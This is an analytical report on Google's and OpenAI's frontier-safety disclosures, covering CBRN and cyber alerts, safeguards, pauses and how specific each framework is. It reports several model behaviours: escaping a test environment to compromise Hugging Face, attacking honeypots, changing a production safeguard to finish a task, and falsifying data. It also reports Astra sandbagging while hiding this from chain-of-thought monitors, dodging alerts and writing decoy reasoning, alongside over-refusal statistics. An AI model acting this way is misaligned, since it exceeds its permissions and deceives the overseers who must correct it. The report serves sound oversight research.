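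Google's thresholds also reflect what it thinks a test leaves out. On a set of machine learning research tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's best solutions scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written ones. This raised no alert because Google had set the threshold above human performance. It reasoned that the tasks are especially easy for AI because they take only hours and need little background knowledge. This is sensible, but it means a model can match human experts on some tasks without raising an alert, yet raise one on another test by solving half of the hard problems. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether a model reached an alert threshold.

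### Releasing Deep Think with the CCL undecided

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google ran the full set of evaluations on it because it was so much more capable than earlier models. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published when the model launched on 1 August, Google judged that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for the CCL "CBRN Uplift Level 1". A model reached that CCL if it gave a person with few resources a substantially better chance of causing mass casualties.

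This alert came mainly from expert judgement. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but judged that the model was substantially more helpful than web searches for some stages. The model also scored higher than any earlier Gemini model on multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry, although Google considers the knowledge they test necessary but far from sufficient for an attack.

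Google could not say whether the model had reached the CCL and wrote that it needed further study. It released the model anyway, with safeguards for the CBRN risk:

- Measures in the model and the surrounding system stop dangerous answers, and rate limits slow down anyone trying to extract them.
- An automated system reviews usage after the fact and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers, including CBRN specialists.
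- Google can disable accounts after a human has confirmed serious misuse.
- Red teams keep testing the safeguards, including with universal jailbreaks.

Reviewing usage after the fact lets Google use slower, more powerful checks. This suits the threat because, as Google argues, building such a weapon takes a long time and many exchanges with the model, which gives the company repeated chances to notice the misuse. It is less effective against someone who needs only one or two missing answers.

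Google also stated that its security already met RAND's SL2, the level its framework then required for this CCL. Google has since raised its recommendation to SL2+. Before launch, staff wrote a safety case based on the safeguards and the red-team results, and an internal body, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, reviewed it.

This is the best example in Google's record of a warning changing a release. Google acted as though the model might have reached the CCL, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 in May. Under version 2.0 of the framework, Google could have argued instead that nobody had shown the model had reached it. But like Anthropic, Google had its safeguards ready, so the episode doesn't show what it would do if they were late.

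When it launched the model, Google also had only interim results from outside CBRN testers, who continued testing afterward. They had found that the model's answers were sometimes specific and actionable but also contained errors that only an expert would catch. Google ran its own evaluations on a preliminary version of the system, which it believed differed too little from the released version to affect the assessment.

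In the model card, Google listed uses such as mathematical discovery and algorithm development but did not weigh the model's benefits against the CBRN risk. It acknowledged that the model sometimes refused harmless requests. The model's score for following instructions while remaining safe was 9.9% below that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not say how much of that drop, if any, came from the new safeguards.

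### Gemini 3 Pro and the harder cyber test

By November 2025, Google's reason for considering the cyber CCL unmet no longer held. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google counted them after its experts concluded that the model could probably have solved them properly.

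Google had expected the test to become too easy for its models and had commissioned a harder one. Each of the older challenges tests a single bottleneck, such as writing code to exploit a known weakness. Each of the 13 new ones simulates a whole attack, in which the model may have to scout the target, exploit one weakness, map the network and then exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. Based on these preliminary results, Google again judged that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL.

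A score of 0 out of 13 is good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence about the CCL, which concerns help to human attackers. A model that does 90% of the work in every simulated attack and then gets stuck on one step would score zero, yet it would save most of the cost for an attacker who can do that step. Google itself treats partial automation of the key skills as a way for AI to make sophisticated attacks cheaper. Its experts could look for partial progress in the records of the model's attempts, but Google did not publish how far the model got.

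For its threat modelling, Google had also gone through more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, with one or two specialists for each. It estimated the cost of each phase and asked how much of the phase AI could foreseeably automate. Google used this work to interpret its test results but didn't publish an estimate of how much Gemini 3 Pro would have reduced the cost of those attacks. Such an estimate would have supported the verdict much better than the zero does.

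Google had also changed the definition of the CCL two months earlier, in version 3.0 of the framework. It replaced the tenfold cost reduction with enough help in high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is closer to what matters, since a tenfold saving on an attack nobody wants to carry out does little harm. It is also harder to check, because an outsider could try to estimate a cost reduction, but expected harm also depends on the unknown number of attempts.

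Comparisons between models are also difficult because Google changed its testing. It made a few of the older challenges harder before it tested Deep Think, which solved only 4 of the hard ones. Gemini 3 Pro then had tools that earlier models lacked, including web search, and could take more steps. Google acknowledges that this prevents a strict comparison and says it cares more about measuring the newest model accurately, which is the right priority for safety. Still, the jump from 6 to 11 partly reflects better testing, and Google did not separate that effect from gains in capability.

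### The CBRN alert that went away

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold, although Deep Think, an earlier model, had. In August, Google had left open whether Deep Think had also reached the CCL. It now announced that further analysis showed Deep Think had not, but it did not provide that analysis.

Several evaluations supported the new verdict on Gemini 3 Pro. Expert red teams compared the model with what an attacker could find on the web and found that it mostly saved time in biology, chemistry and radiology. Its answers on nuclear topics were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that was new. On a virology lab troubleshooting test, it showed no statistically significant change. Outside testers found that it saved time for technically trained users but barely helped, or even hindered, people with less training.

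Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped to fund. Novices attempted physical laboratory tasks relevant to a biological threat, some with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others with only the internet. These tasks are much closer to the real danger than a multiple-choice test, but the trial used an older Gemini model.

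But Google had also changed the threshold. The new CCL, like its cyber counterpart, depends on additional expected harm at a severe scale, and it covers people with low to medium resources, while the old one covered only people with few resources. Google considers the new framework better calibrated to real harm. It may be right, but the model, the definition and the evidence all changed at once, so nobody outside Google can tell which change removed the alert. Google could have resolved this by also publishing its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro under the old definition.

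The change had less practical effect than it might have. Google kept CBRN and cyber safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. It also added to its process the rule it had followed with Deep Think: if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it says so and applies mitigations accordingly.

Google found that Gemini 3 Pro reached no alert thresholds in the other domains. In a study with 610 participants, the model changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than printed arguments did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Gemini 3 Pro's research score stayed well below the threshold for ML R&D. It passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth. Outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", and Google's specialists replied that a model with so little stealth was very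 unlikely to cause severe harm. Google also noticed that the model sometimes recognised that it was in an artificial environment, which could undermine any of these results. Automated checks in every domain found no sign that it was underperforming on purpose.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4

Google disclosed that Gemini 3.1 Pro had also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, and that mitigations remained active, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms.

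With Gemini 4, Google began to use the deployment context as a safeguard. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the first model of the series in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google offered it first to a select group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. According to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026), these users got the model without its cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait. Google published its dedicated safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October.

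Gemini 4 Carbon came four weeks after Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, presented it as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reported that cyber defenders again got it first.

Google says that Argon found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. A blanket restriction would have delayed this kind of benefit. But early access without guardrails makes vetting far more important, because a criminal who takes over a defender's account faces fewer obstacles than one with an ordinary account.

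The restricted releases do not show that Argon or Carbon had reached the cyber CCL. Google's framework allows it to add safeguards before a model reaches that level, and a company may also restrict a release for commercial reasons or to help defenders. The lack of guardrails for vetted users does not show that the models were below the CCL either, because version 3.1 does not require deployment mitigations for a small release to trusted testers.

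On ML R&D, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" from Argon, although some parts of the work were becoming automated with humans still involved. This suggests that Argon had not reached the CCL for acceleration, which requires AI progress to have sped up substantially. Google's CCL verdicts are firmly negative up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither the Argon finding nor the staged releases settle whether Argon or Carbon had reached any other CCL or a TCL.

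### How the disclosures compare with a full plan

Google DeepMind says on its website that its safety reports include its full evaluation results and "mitigation plans". The table compares what Google disclosed after three of the alerts with the main parts of a mitigation plan.

| Part of the plan | Gemini 2.5 Pro response plan (cyber) | Deep Think (CBRN) | Gemini 3 Pro (cyber) |
|---|---|---|---|
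| Finding | Scores, without the alert threshold | Summary of expert judgement | Scores, without the alert threshold |
| Security | Not specified | RAND SL2 | Kinds of measure, without a level |
| Deployment mitigations | Not specified | Blocking, rate limits, monitoring and account bans | Safety training, filters and rules on what to refuse |
| Tests of the safeguards | Not specified | Red-teaming, without results or a pass mark | Red-teaming, without results or a pass mark |
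| Safety case | Not mentioned | Written and reviewed, but not published | Not mentioned |
| Who approved the release | Not specified | Responsibility and Safety Council | "Google's internal decision making processes" |
| Next assessment | More frequent tests, without an interval | Further study, without a date | After a material gain in capability |

Google's description of the Deep Think safeguards comes closest to a full plan, but it doesn't show how well they work. Google could have published the same description whether a red team had broken the safeguards in an hour or failed to break them after a thousand hours. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google likewise assessed that its cyber safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed", but gave no number or evidence to support this.

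The Gemini 3 Pro report gives more useful detail on what the safeguards are meant to block. Google wants the model to refuse concrete help with an attack but to provide information that is generic or easy to find in a textbook. In cybersecurity, the model may analyse publicly known weaknesses and discuss offensive techniques in general, as long as no specific target is involved and the answer gives little extra help. An outside researcher can test a rule like this by sending the model some requests it should answer and some it should refuse. However, Google did not name the security level or the body that approved the release, both of which it had disclosed for Deep Think.

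Google kept the details of its CBRN threat models secret to prevent misuse. That is a good reason, since publishing a list of the questions that stump an attacker would be dangerous. But it doesn't justify withholding the number of hours its red teams spent, the share of their harmful requests that succeeded, or the date by which Google expected to decide whether Deep Think had reached the CCL.

Google did better when measured against its own framework. It ran the evaluations, reported the alerts, and had extra safeguards and a reviewed safety case in place before launching the one model that might have been at a CCL. For the other alerts, the framework required little more than a response plan, and it did not require Google to publish targets. Most of the gaps are therefore in Google's commitments rather than its compliance with them. The GovAI review's complaint about reliance on internal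 judgement applies to Google's practice as much as to the framework's text.

Google gives misuse safeguards their own chapter in the Argon report to fill the largest gap. The chapter includes separate evaluations of how well the safeguards cover cyber and CBRN requests and how well they withstand jailbreaks, with a method for grading jailbreak severity.

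## What did OpenAI do when Astra approached its highest cyber threshold?

Google did not place any of those four Gemini models at a critical capability level, but OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, its own highest threshold, because of the danger of cyberattacks. OpenAI released the model two days after saying so.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical threshold, and listed its first steps |
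| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, a longer hold on its largest run, and new monitoring |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and described the safeguards for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra and published the system card, its report on the model's tests and safeguards |
| 28 September | Published early guidelines for safety cases in training |
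| 18 November | Published an outline of its safeguards from research to release |

### The first warning

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, and published it the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had not finished testing. It treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason to act, as Google had with Deep Think, and took these steps:

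- It tightened security around Astra, with isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and encryption of the weights.
- It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls.
- It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.
- It planned tests by government agencies and AI safety organisations, and recommended security controls for outside testers.

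The best thing about OpenAI's announcement is its speed. OpenAI made it before releasing Astra, whereas Google disclosed Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber alert after users already had the model. But OpenAI listed measures without dates or targets, so readers could not tell what result would allow the paused work to resume or the model to go on sale.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that technical staff had said at the Black Hat security conference earlier that week that OpenAI was already slowing its testing while it improved security. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that lawmakers in Washington were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after a run of incidents at several developers.

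### How this differed from the biology plan of June 2025

OpenAI said its response followed the same principle it had applied to biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it outlined plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls.

The two cases differ in when OpenAI gave a public warning and when it required safeguards. It published the biology plan before any model had reached High, a level at which it requires most safeguards only before release, so staff could build them while training continued. With Astra, the first public warning came when the model might already have passed the Critical threshold, where OpenAI requires safeguards during development. That left almost no buffer, so OpenAI had to pause work.

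OpenAI had an earlier signal in February 2026, when it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch. The signal gave it about six months to prepare for Critical, but the pauses in August suggest that it had not used that time to bring its research environments up to the standard a Critical model needs.

OpenAI is preparing for the Critical threshold earlier in biology than it did in cybersecurity. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four threat scenarios in development, a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, and four tests of skills an expert might need to design a new pathogen, each with a provisional threshold. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on a test of predicting how well variants of a harmless virus shell assemble, and was much further from the thresholds on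 the other three. Outsiders can track these gaps from one model to the next. OpenAI published no comparable figure for Critical in cybersecurity, so outsiders could not have tracked how close Astra's predecessors were to that threshold.

### What OpenAI paused, and why

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models other than Astra had escaped their closed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Afterwards, it paused some reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, OpenAI added that its largest planned run was still on hold, and that many Astra jobs would stay paused until staff had moved them to more secure environments, with priority given to safety and alignment work. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

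It is hard to say how much of this the Critical threshold caused. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connected the pause to the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development at Critical, and reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. But in its September account, OpenAI said the two-week pause began with the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden the training infrastructure, though it had told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident. Only the restrictions of 7 August clearly follow from Astra's test results.

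OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls, and the large run restarted four days before OpenAI declared the model Critical. By then the company considered its new requirements met, so the formal halt rule may never have had to stop any work by itself. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but that "neither is stopping". Anthropic said at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, though it paused general releases of its new models in November.

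Even so, OpenAI held back training because its safeguards were not ready, and it accepted a delay it could have avoided by interpreting its tests more generously. This is better evidence that a developer will stop than the releases of Deep Think and Claude Opus 4 provide, because their safeguards were ready in time.

The new monitoring also took a lot of compute, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Constantin reported the same figure. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it thought most dangerous. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, and for all use of Astra with tools.

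The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. Up to an hour can therefore pass between detection and the pause, even if everyone meets these targets. That is quick for a human team, but a fast agent can do a lot in an hour, which is a good reason to limit its network access as well.

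### The evidence that Astra was Critical

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits, at every level of severity, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

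One standard test, ExploitBench, had stopped being informative. It measures whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. But these flaws were already public, and Astra might have learned about them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one. The score therefore partly measures memory, a problem testers call contamination.

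OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still succeeded much more often than Sol and wrote far less text. It also found and used two unreported flaws. The new test largely resolves the concern about memory, but it still starts from flaws that somebody else has found, whereas the definition of Critical concerns unknown ones.

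The expert-led assessments come closest to the definition. OpenAI's specialists asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that copy turned out to lack some of the public version's protections. It needed 12 more hours to break into the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the companies and projects responsible for the software and withheld the products' names.

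Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Two products in a laboratory are not obviously "many" critical systems. A developer looking for a reason to rate Astra only High could have used Irregular's findings, much as Google used Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0 out of 13. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, which slowed the company down. This seems right, because underestimating such a model would be much worse than overestimating it.

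### Keeping malicious users away from the capability

OpenAI planned for severe harm both from malicious users directing Astra and from Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. It considered three kinds of catastrophe that malicious users could cause: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. It also considered people who split a harmful project across sessions or accounts, and criminals who take over a trusted user's account.

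The first safeguard is the model's own refusals. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI's attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

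A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough alone. If an attacker tries ten different jailbreaks, and each has an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. For Sol it would be over 99%. The test covers only the model, however, and in the product a successful prompt still has to get past other safeguards:

- Classifiers look for dangerous patterns in the model's internal activity. If they find one, the answer pauses while another check decides whether to block it.
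- A fast classifier scans conversations for risky topics and passes them to a slower model that judges the content.
- Accounts that look suspicious get stricter refusals and closer monitoring, and OpenAI can suspend or ban them.

OpenAI also tested the whole set of safeguards together. One part of its automated red-teaming used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, counting only the computing used to run the model under attack. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see at which stage the safeguards had blocked them, an advantage that real attackers lack.

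OpenAI published much more about its safeguards than Google did about those on Deep Think or Gemini 3 Pro. But it did not say what refusal rate would have delayed the launch, or how many hours the four companies spent.

### Stopping Astra from acting without permission

OpenAI relies mainly on alignment to prevent unauthorised actions, meaning that Astra should not try to exceed its task. Monitoring is a second layer. Astra also had to pass new alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

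After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI designed one test that gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises and placed a decoy, or honeypot, in the surrounding system. A model could get a solution by attacking the decoy, which was outside its assignment. OpenAI reported on 1 September that, without the usual cyber safeguards, Sol attacked the decoy in 56% of tests and Astra in 0%. Sol's figure is 55.4% in the system card and 59.6% in a slightly revised test later that month, while Astra's stayed at zero.

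The UK government's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from a similar test. It simulated difficult cyber exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but not when the person writing them has failed to foresee a problem, as is generally the case in accidents of this kind.

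Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes it was right. The result is less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated. The institute was still studying this, and noted that before real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated. OpenAI's result of zero is also uncertain, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

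OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged 34 serious unauthorised actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one case, Astra changed a safeguard that restricted which code could go into production, in order to finish an urgent request. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, so part of Astra's lower count could come from Astra revealing less in that reasoning, although this seems unlikely to explain a halving.

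After release, OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use in most of its products. The monitor can pause or end a task, and users of some products can review what happened and let the task continue. In some API uses, the monitor can send an alert but cannot stop the work automatically. The monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can also occur before it reacts.

### Wide release, narrow access

OpenAI released Astra widely but withheld some of its abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that ordinary users could have it review code for security but were blocked from using it to create exploits. A small group of testers got access for advanced cyber work first, and a wider group of verified defenders was to get it later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

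In OpenAI's tests, when asked to prove a flaw was real by building an exploit, Astra completed 2.4% of requests under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For authorised attack exercises, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a set of arbitrary cyber requests that go beyond the programme's purpose. Individual members must turn on extra account security, which addresses the danger of a stolen account.

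OpenAI's approach is a practical way to use deployment context, because only a small number of people get the dangerous abilities and everyone else can still use the model for other work. With Gemini 4 Argon, Google first gave defenders a version without cyber guardrails while ordinary users waited. OpenAI's approach delivers the general benefits sooner, but it also lets millions of people look for weaknesses in the safeguards from the first day.

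OpenAI accepted that legitimate users would face more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that the monitor might slow or stop harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A test of the biology safeguards gives an idea of the tradeoff. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI chose its cyber restrictions by judgement, as Google does, and has not published an estimate of how much they hinder defenders or how much harm they prevent.

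### Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

The most troubling finding is that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, was less useful for monitoring than Sol's. A monitor can catch a bad plan early if the model writes it down there. OpenAI acknowledged this difference in its *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch.

One cause is that Astra needs to write less. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well it solves mathematics problems without written reasoning. It estimated Astra's time horizon, the length of problem the model can solve half the time, at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before.

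Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. In one set of tests, OpenAI told models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as using no capital letters. When the reasoning was about a thousand tokens (word fragments) long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. When asked to identify a historical figure without thinking about the question, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly.

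OpenAI told Sol and Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably detect covert underperformance by Astra. Nothing indicates that Astra underperformed deliberately in its real capability tests, but the findings that it is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement depend on it having tried.

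OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside innocent text. A monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning caught every attack on the honeypot, and a specialised monitor with full information caught nearly all sabotage attempts. OpenAI's production monitor did worse because Astra sometimes avoided triggering the alert that pages the security team.

OpenAI released the model because most of these failures occurred when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, and because its alignment results were better than Sol's. This argument is reasonable for one release but weaker as a policy, because better alignment scores are less reassuring when the model is also better at noticing tests and managing what it reveals. OpenAI promises to limit further decline in monitoring unless it finds other ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations,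 but it has not said how much decline would be too much. A numerical limit would be especially useful here because OpenAI could set it before the next model exists.

### How much could outsiders check?

Posts in August and early September told the public about the danger and gave the main findings and safeguards, but most of the evidence came out only on release day, when the system card was published. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had explained in 2025 that the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on such decisions. For Astra, OpenAI gave the public a summary of the safeguards report and withheld details that could help attackers.

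Outside testers had limited time with Astra beforehand. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days. In its simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo judged that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about alignment in either direction, because it had so little time and because Astra, at the highest reasoning effort, showed awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. The UK institute could not finish its tests of monitoring in long tasks and made no claim about whether Astra could be monitored overall.

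These are the most specific doubts about the evidence, and they come from organisations that OpenAI invited to test the model. They mainly concern unauthorised actions. The evidence that the safeguards prevent misuse is stronger, because outside attackers tried to break them and OpenAI published at least some of the results. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the alignment chapter of the system card to stress that finding no failures in a test does not show that the model is reliable in other situations. The correction was welcome, but it came six days after the launch.

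Longer access may help next time. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

### Rewriting the Preparedness Framework

In May 2026, before the Astra warning, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on its legal duties and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The framework did not adequately cover how to develop a model safely when the model itself might attack something, so OpenAI had to work this out in August. On 18 August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach and promised to revise the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment.

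The revision was slow to appear. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify its practices, and that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November include one about Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, but no new Preparedness Framework.

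One advantage of the delay was that OpenAI released Astra before rewriting its rules, so it did not first loosen them to make the launch easier. Anthropic had left itself open to the suspicion of doing so when it narrowed its security standard shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI kept changing its practices. Under the safeguards it outlined on 18 November, models train without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This removes much of the delay after someone decides to act, but the 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem.

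OpenAI currently takes these measures, but its framework does not yet require them. It could shorten the tests or reduce the monitoring, which uses a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored, without amending a published promise.

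## Why does publishing a concrete plan matter?

A published promise to keep up this monitoring would let outsiders object if OpenAI cut it back, but only if the promise was specific enough for someone to show that the company had broken it.

In version 3.1 of its framework, Google writes that it will consider deployment mitigations adequate if the added likelihood of harm from a release "has been reduced to an acceptable level". Because Google does not have to define that level beforehand, an outsider could hardly ever show that it had broken this rule. Using the invented figures from the Heron 2 plan, a developer could write instead:

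> We will release the model to the public only if twenty outside testers, each working for 100 hours, find no universal jailbreak and get useful answers to no more than 5% of our 200 harmful requests. The head of the red team will publish the result by 30 April, whether or not the model passes. If it fails, we will not release it until it passes a new test.

A security specialist could now object that a gang of twenty working full time would put in about 3,200 hours in a month, compared with 2,000 in the test, and ask for a longer test. A reporter could ask for the result on 1 May, and anyone with a copy of the promise would notice if the 5% later became 10%. A customer could compare the figure with another developer's, though only roughly, because the harmful requests would differ. An employee who knew that the company had hired only twelve testers could report a breach. Under Google's sentence,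 the same employee could report only a belief that the risk was too high, which management could dispute.

A checkable promise can still be bad. A limit of 5% may be far too lenient for a biological threat, or the developer may have picked easy requests. But people can argue about those choices before release, while the developer can still change them.

Outsiders have already used published standards in this way. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic excluded some insider attacks from its security standard at the last minute. Because Google had claimed to meet SL2, the post could accept that claim as credible and still argue that SL2 was too weak for the danger. OpenAI had not said which attackers it was protected against, so the post could only offer a guess that OpenAI's security was slightly above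 SL2. That left much less to criticise, which may be one reason why companies stay vague.

### How specific are the published frameworks?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies without grading them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, graded the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), using criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

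They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (mainly through safeguards), and governance. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked all 780 for consistency.

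The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. Scores were bound to be low because the researchers deliberately measured a young industry against ones with decades of practice. A fairer comparison is with a framework that matches the best AI company on every criterion, which would score 54%, three times the median. Google DeepMind scored lowest on governance, at 12%. Matching Anthropic's 49% there would alone have raised its total to about 30%.

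The median score for risk treatment was 21%, and Google DeepMind scored 27%. The companies were most specific about security. Amazon scored 74% for its security measures after describing them over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards, though xAI and Naver scored zero. No company scored above 40% for safeguards against misuse. Many listed measures such as filters and monitoring without tying them to a level of capability, and none showed in advance that its measures would be strong enough. Scores were lowest for measures against loss of control, with a median of 6%.

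Stelling and colleagues also found that no company had set a measurable target for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. So none of the twelve frameworks contained a promise like the rewritten one above. Meta has since come closer to setting such a target, with an illustrative refusal test in April 2026.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI promised that outside red teams would test its safeguards. By August, it had removed that promise and changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "may notify". Between versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google replaced a statement that it would update a safety case with one that the case "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also removed a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, from its critical capability level for accelerating AI research. Stelling and colleagues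 acknowledge that such edits can reflect learning and that the companies' practices may not have changed, but they found no clear justification for the edits.

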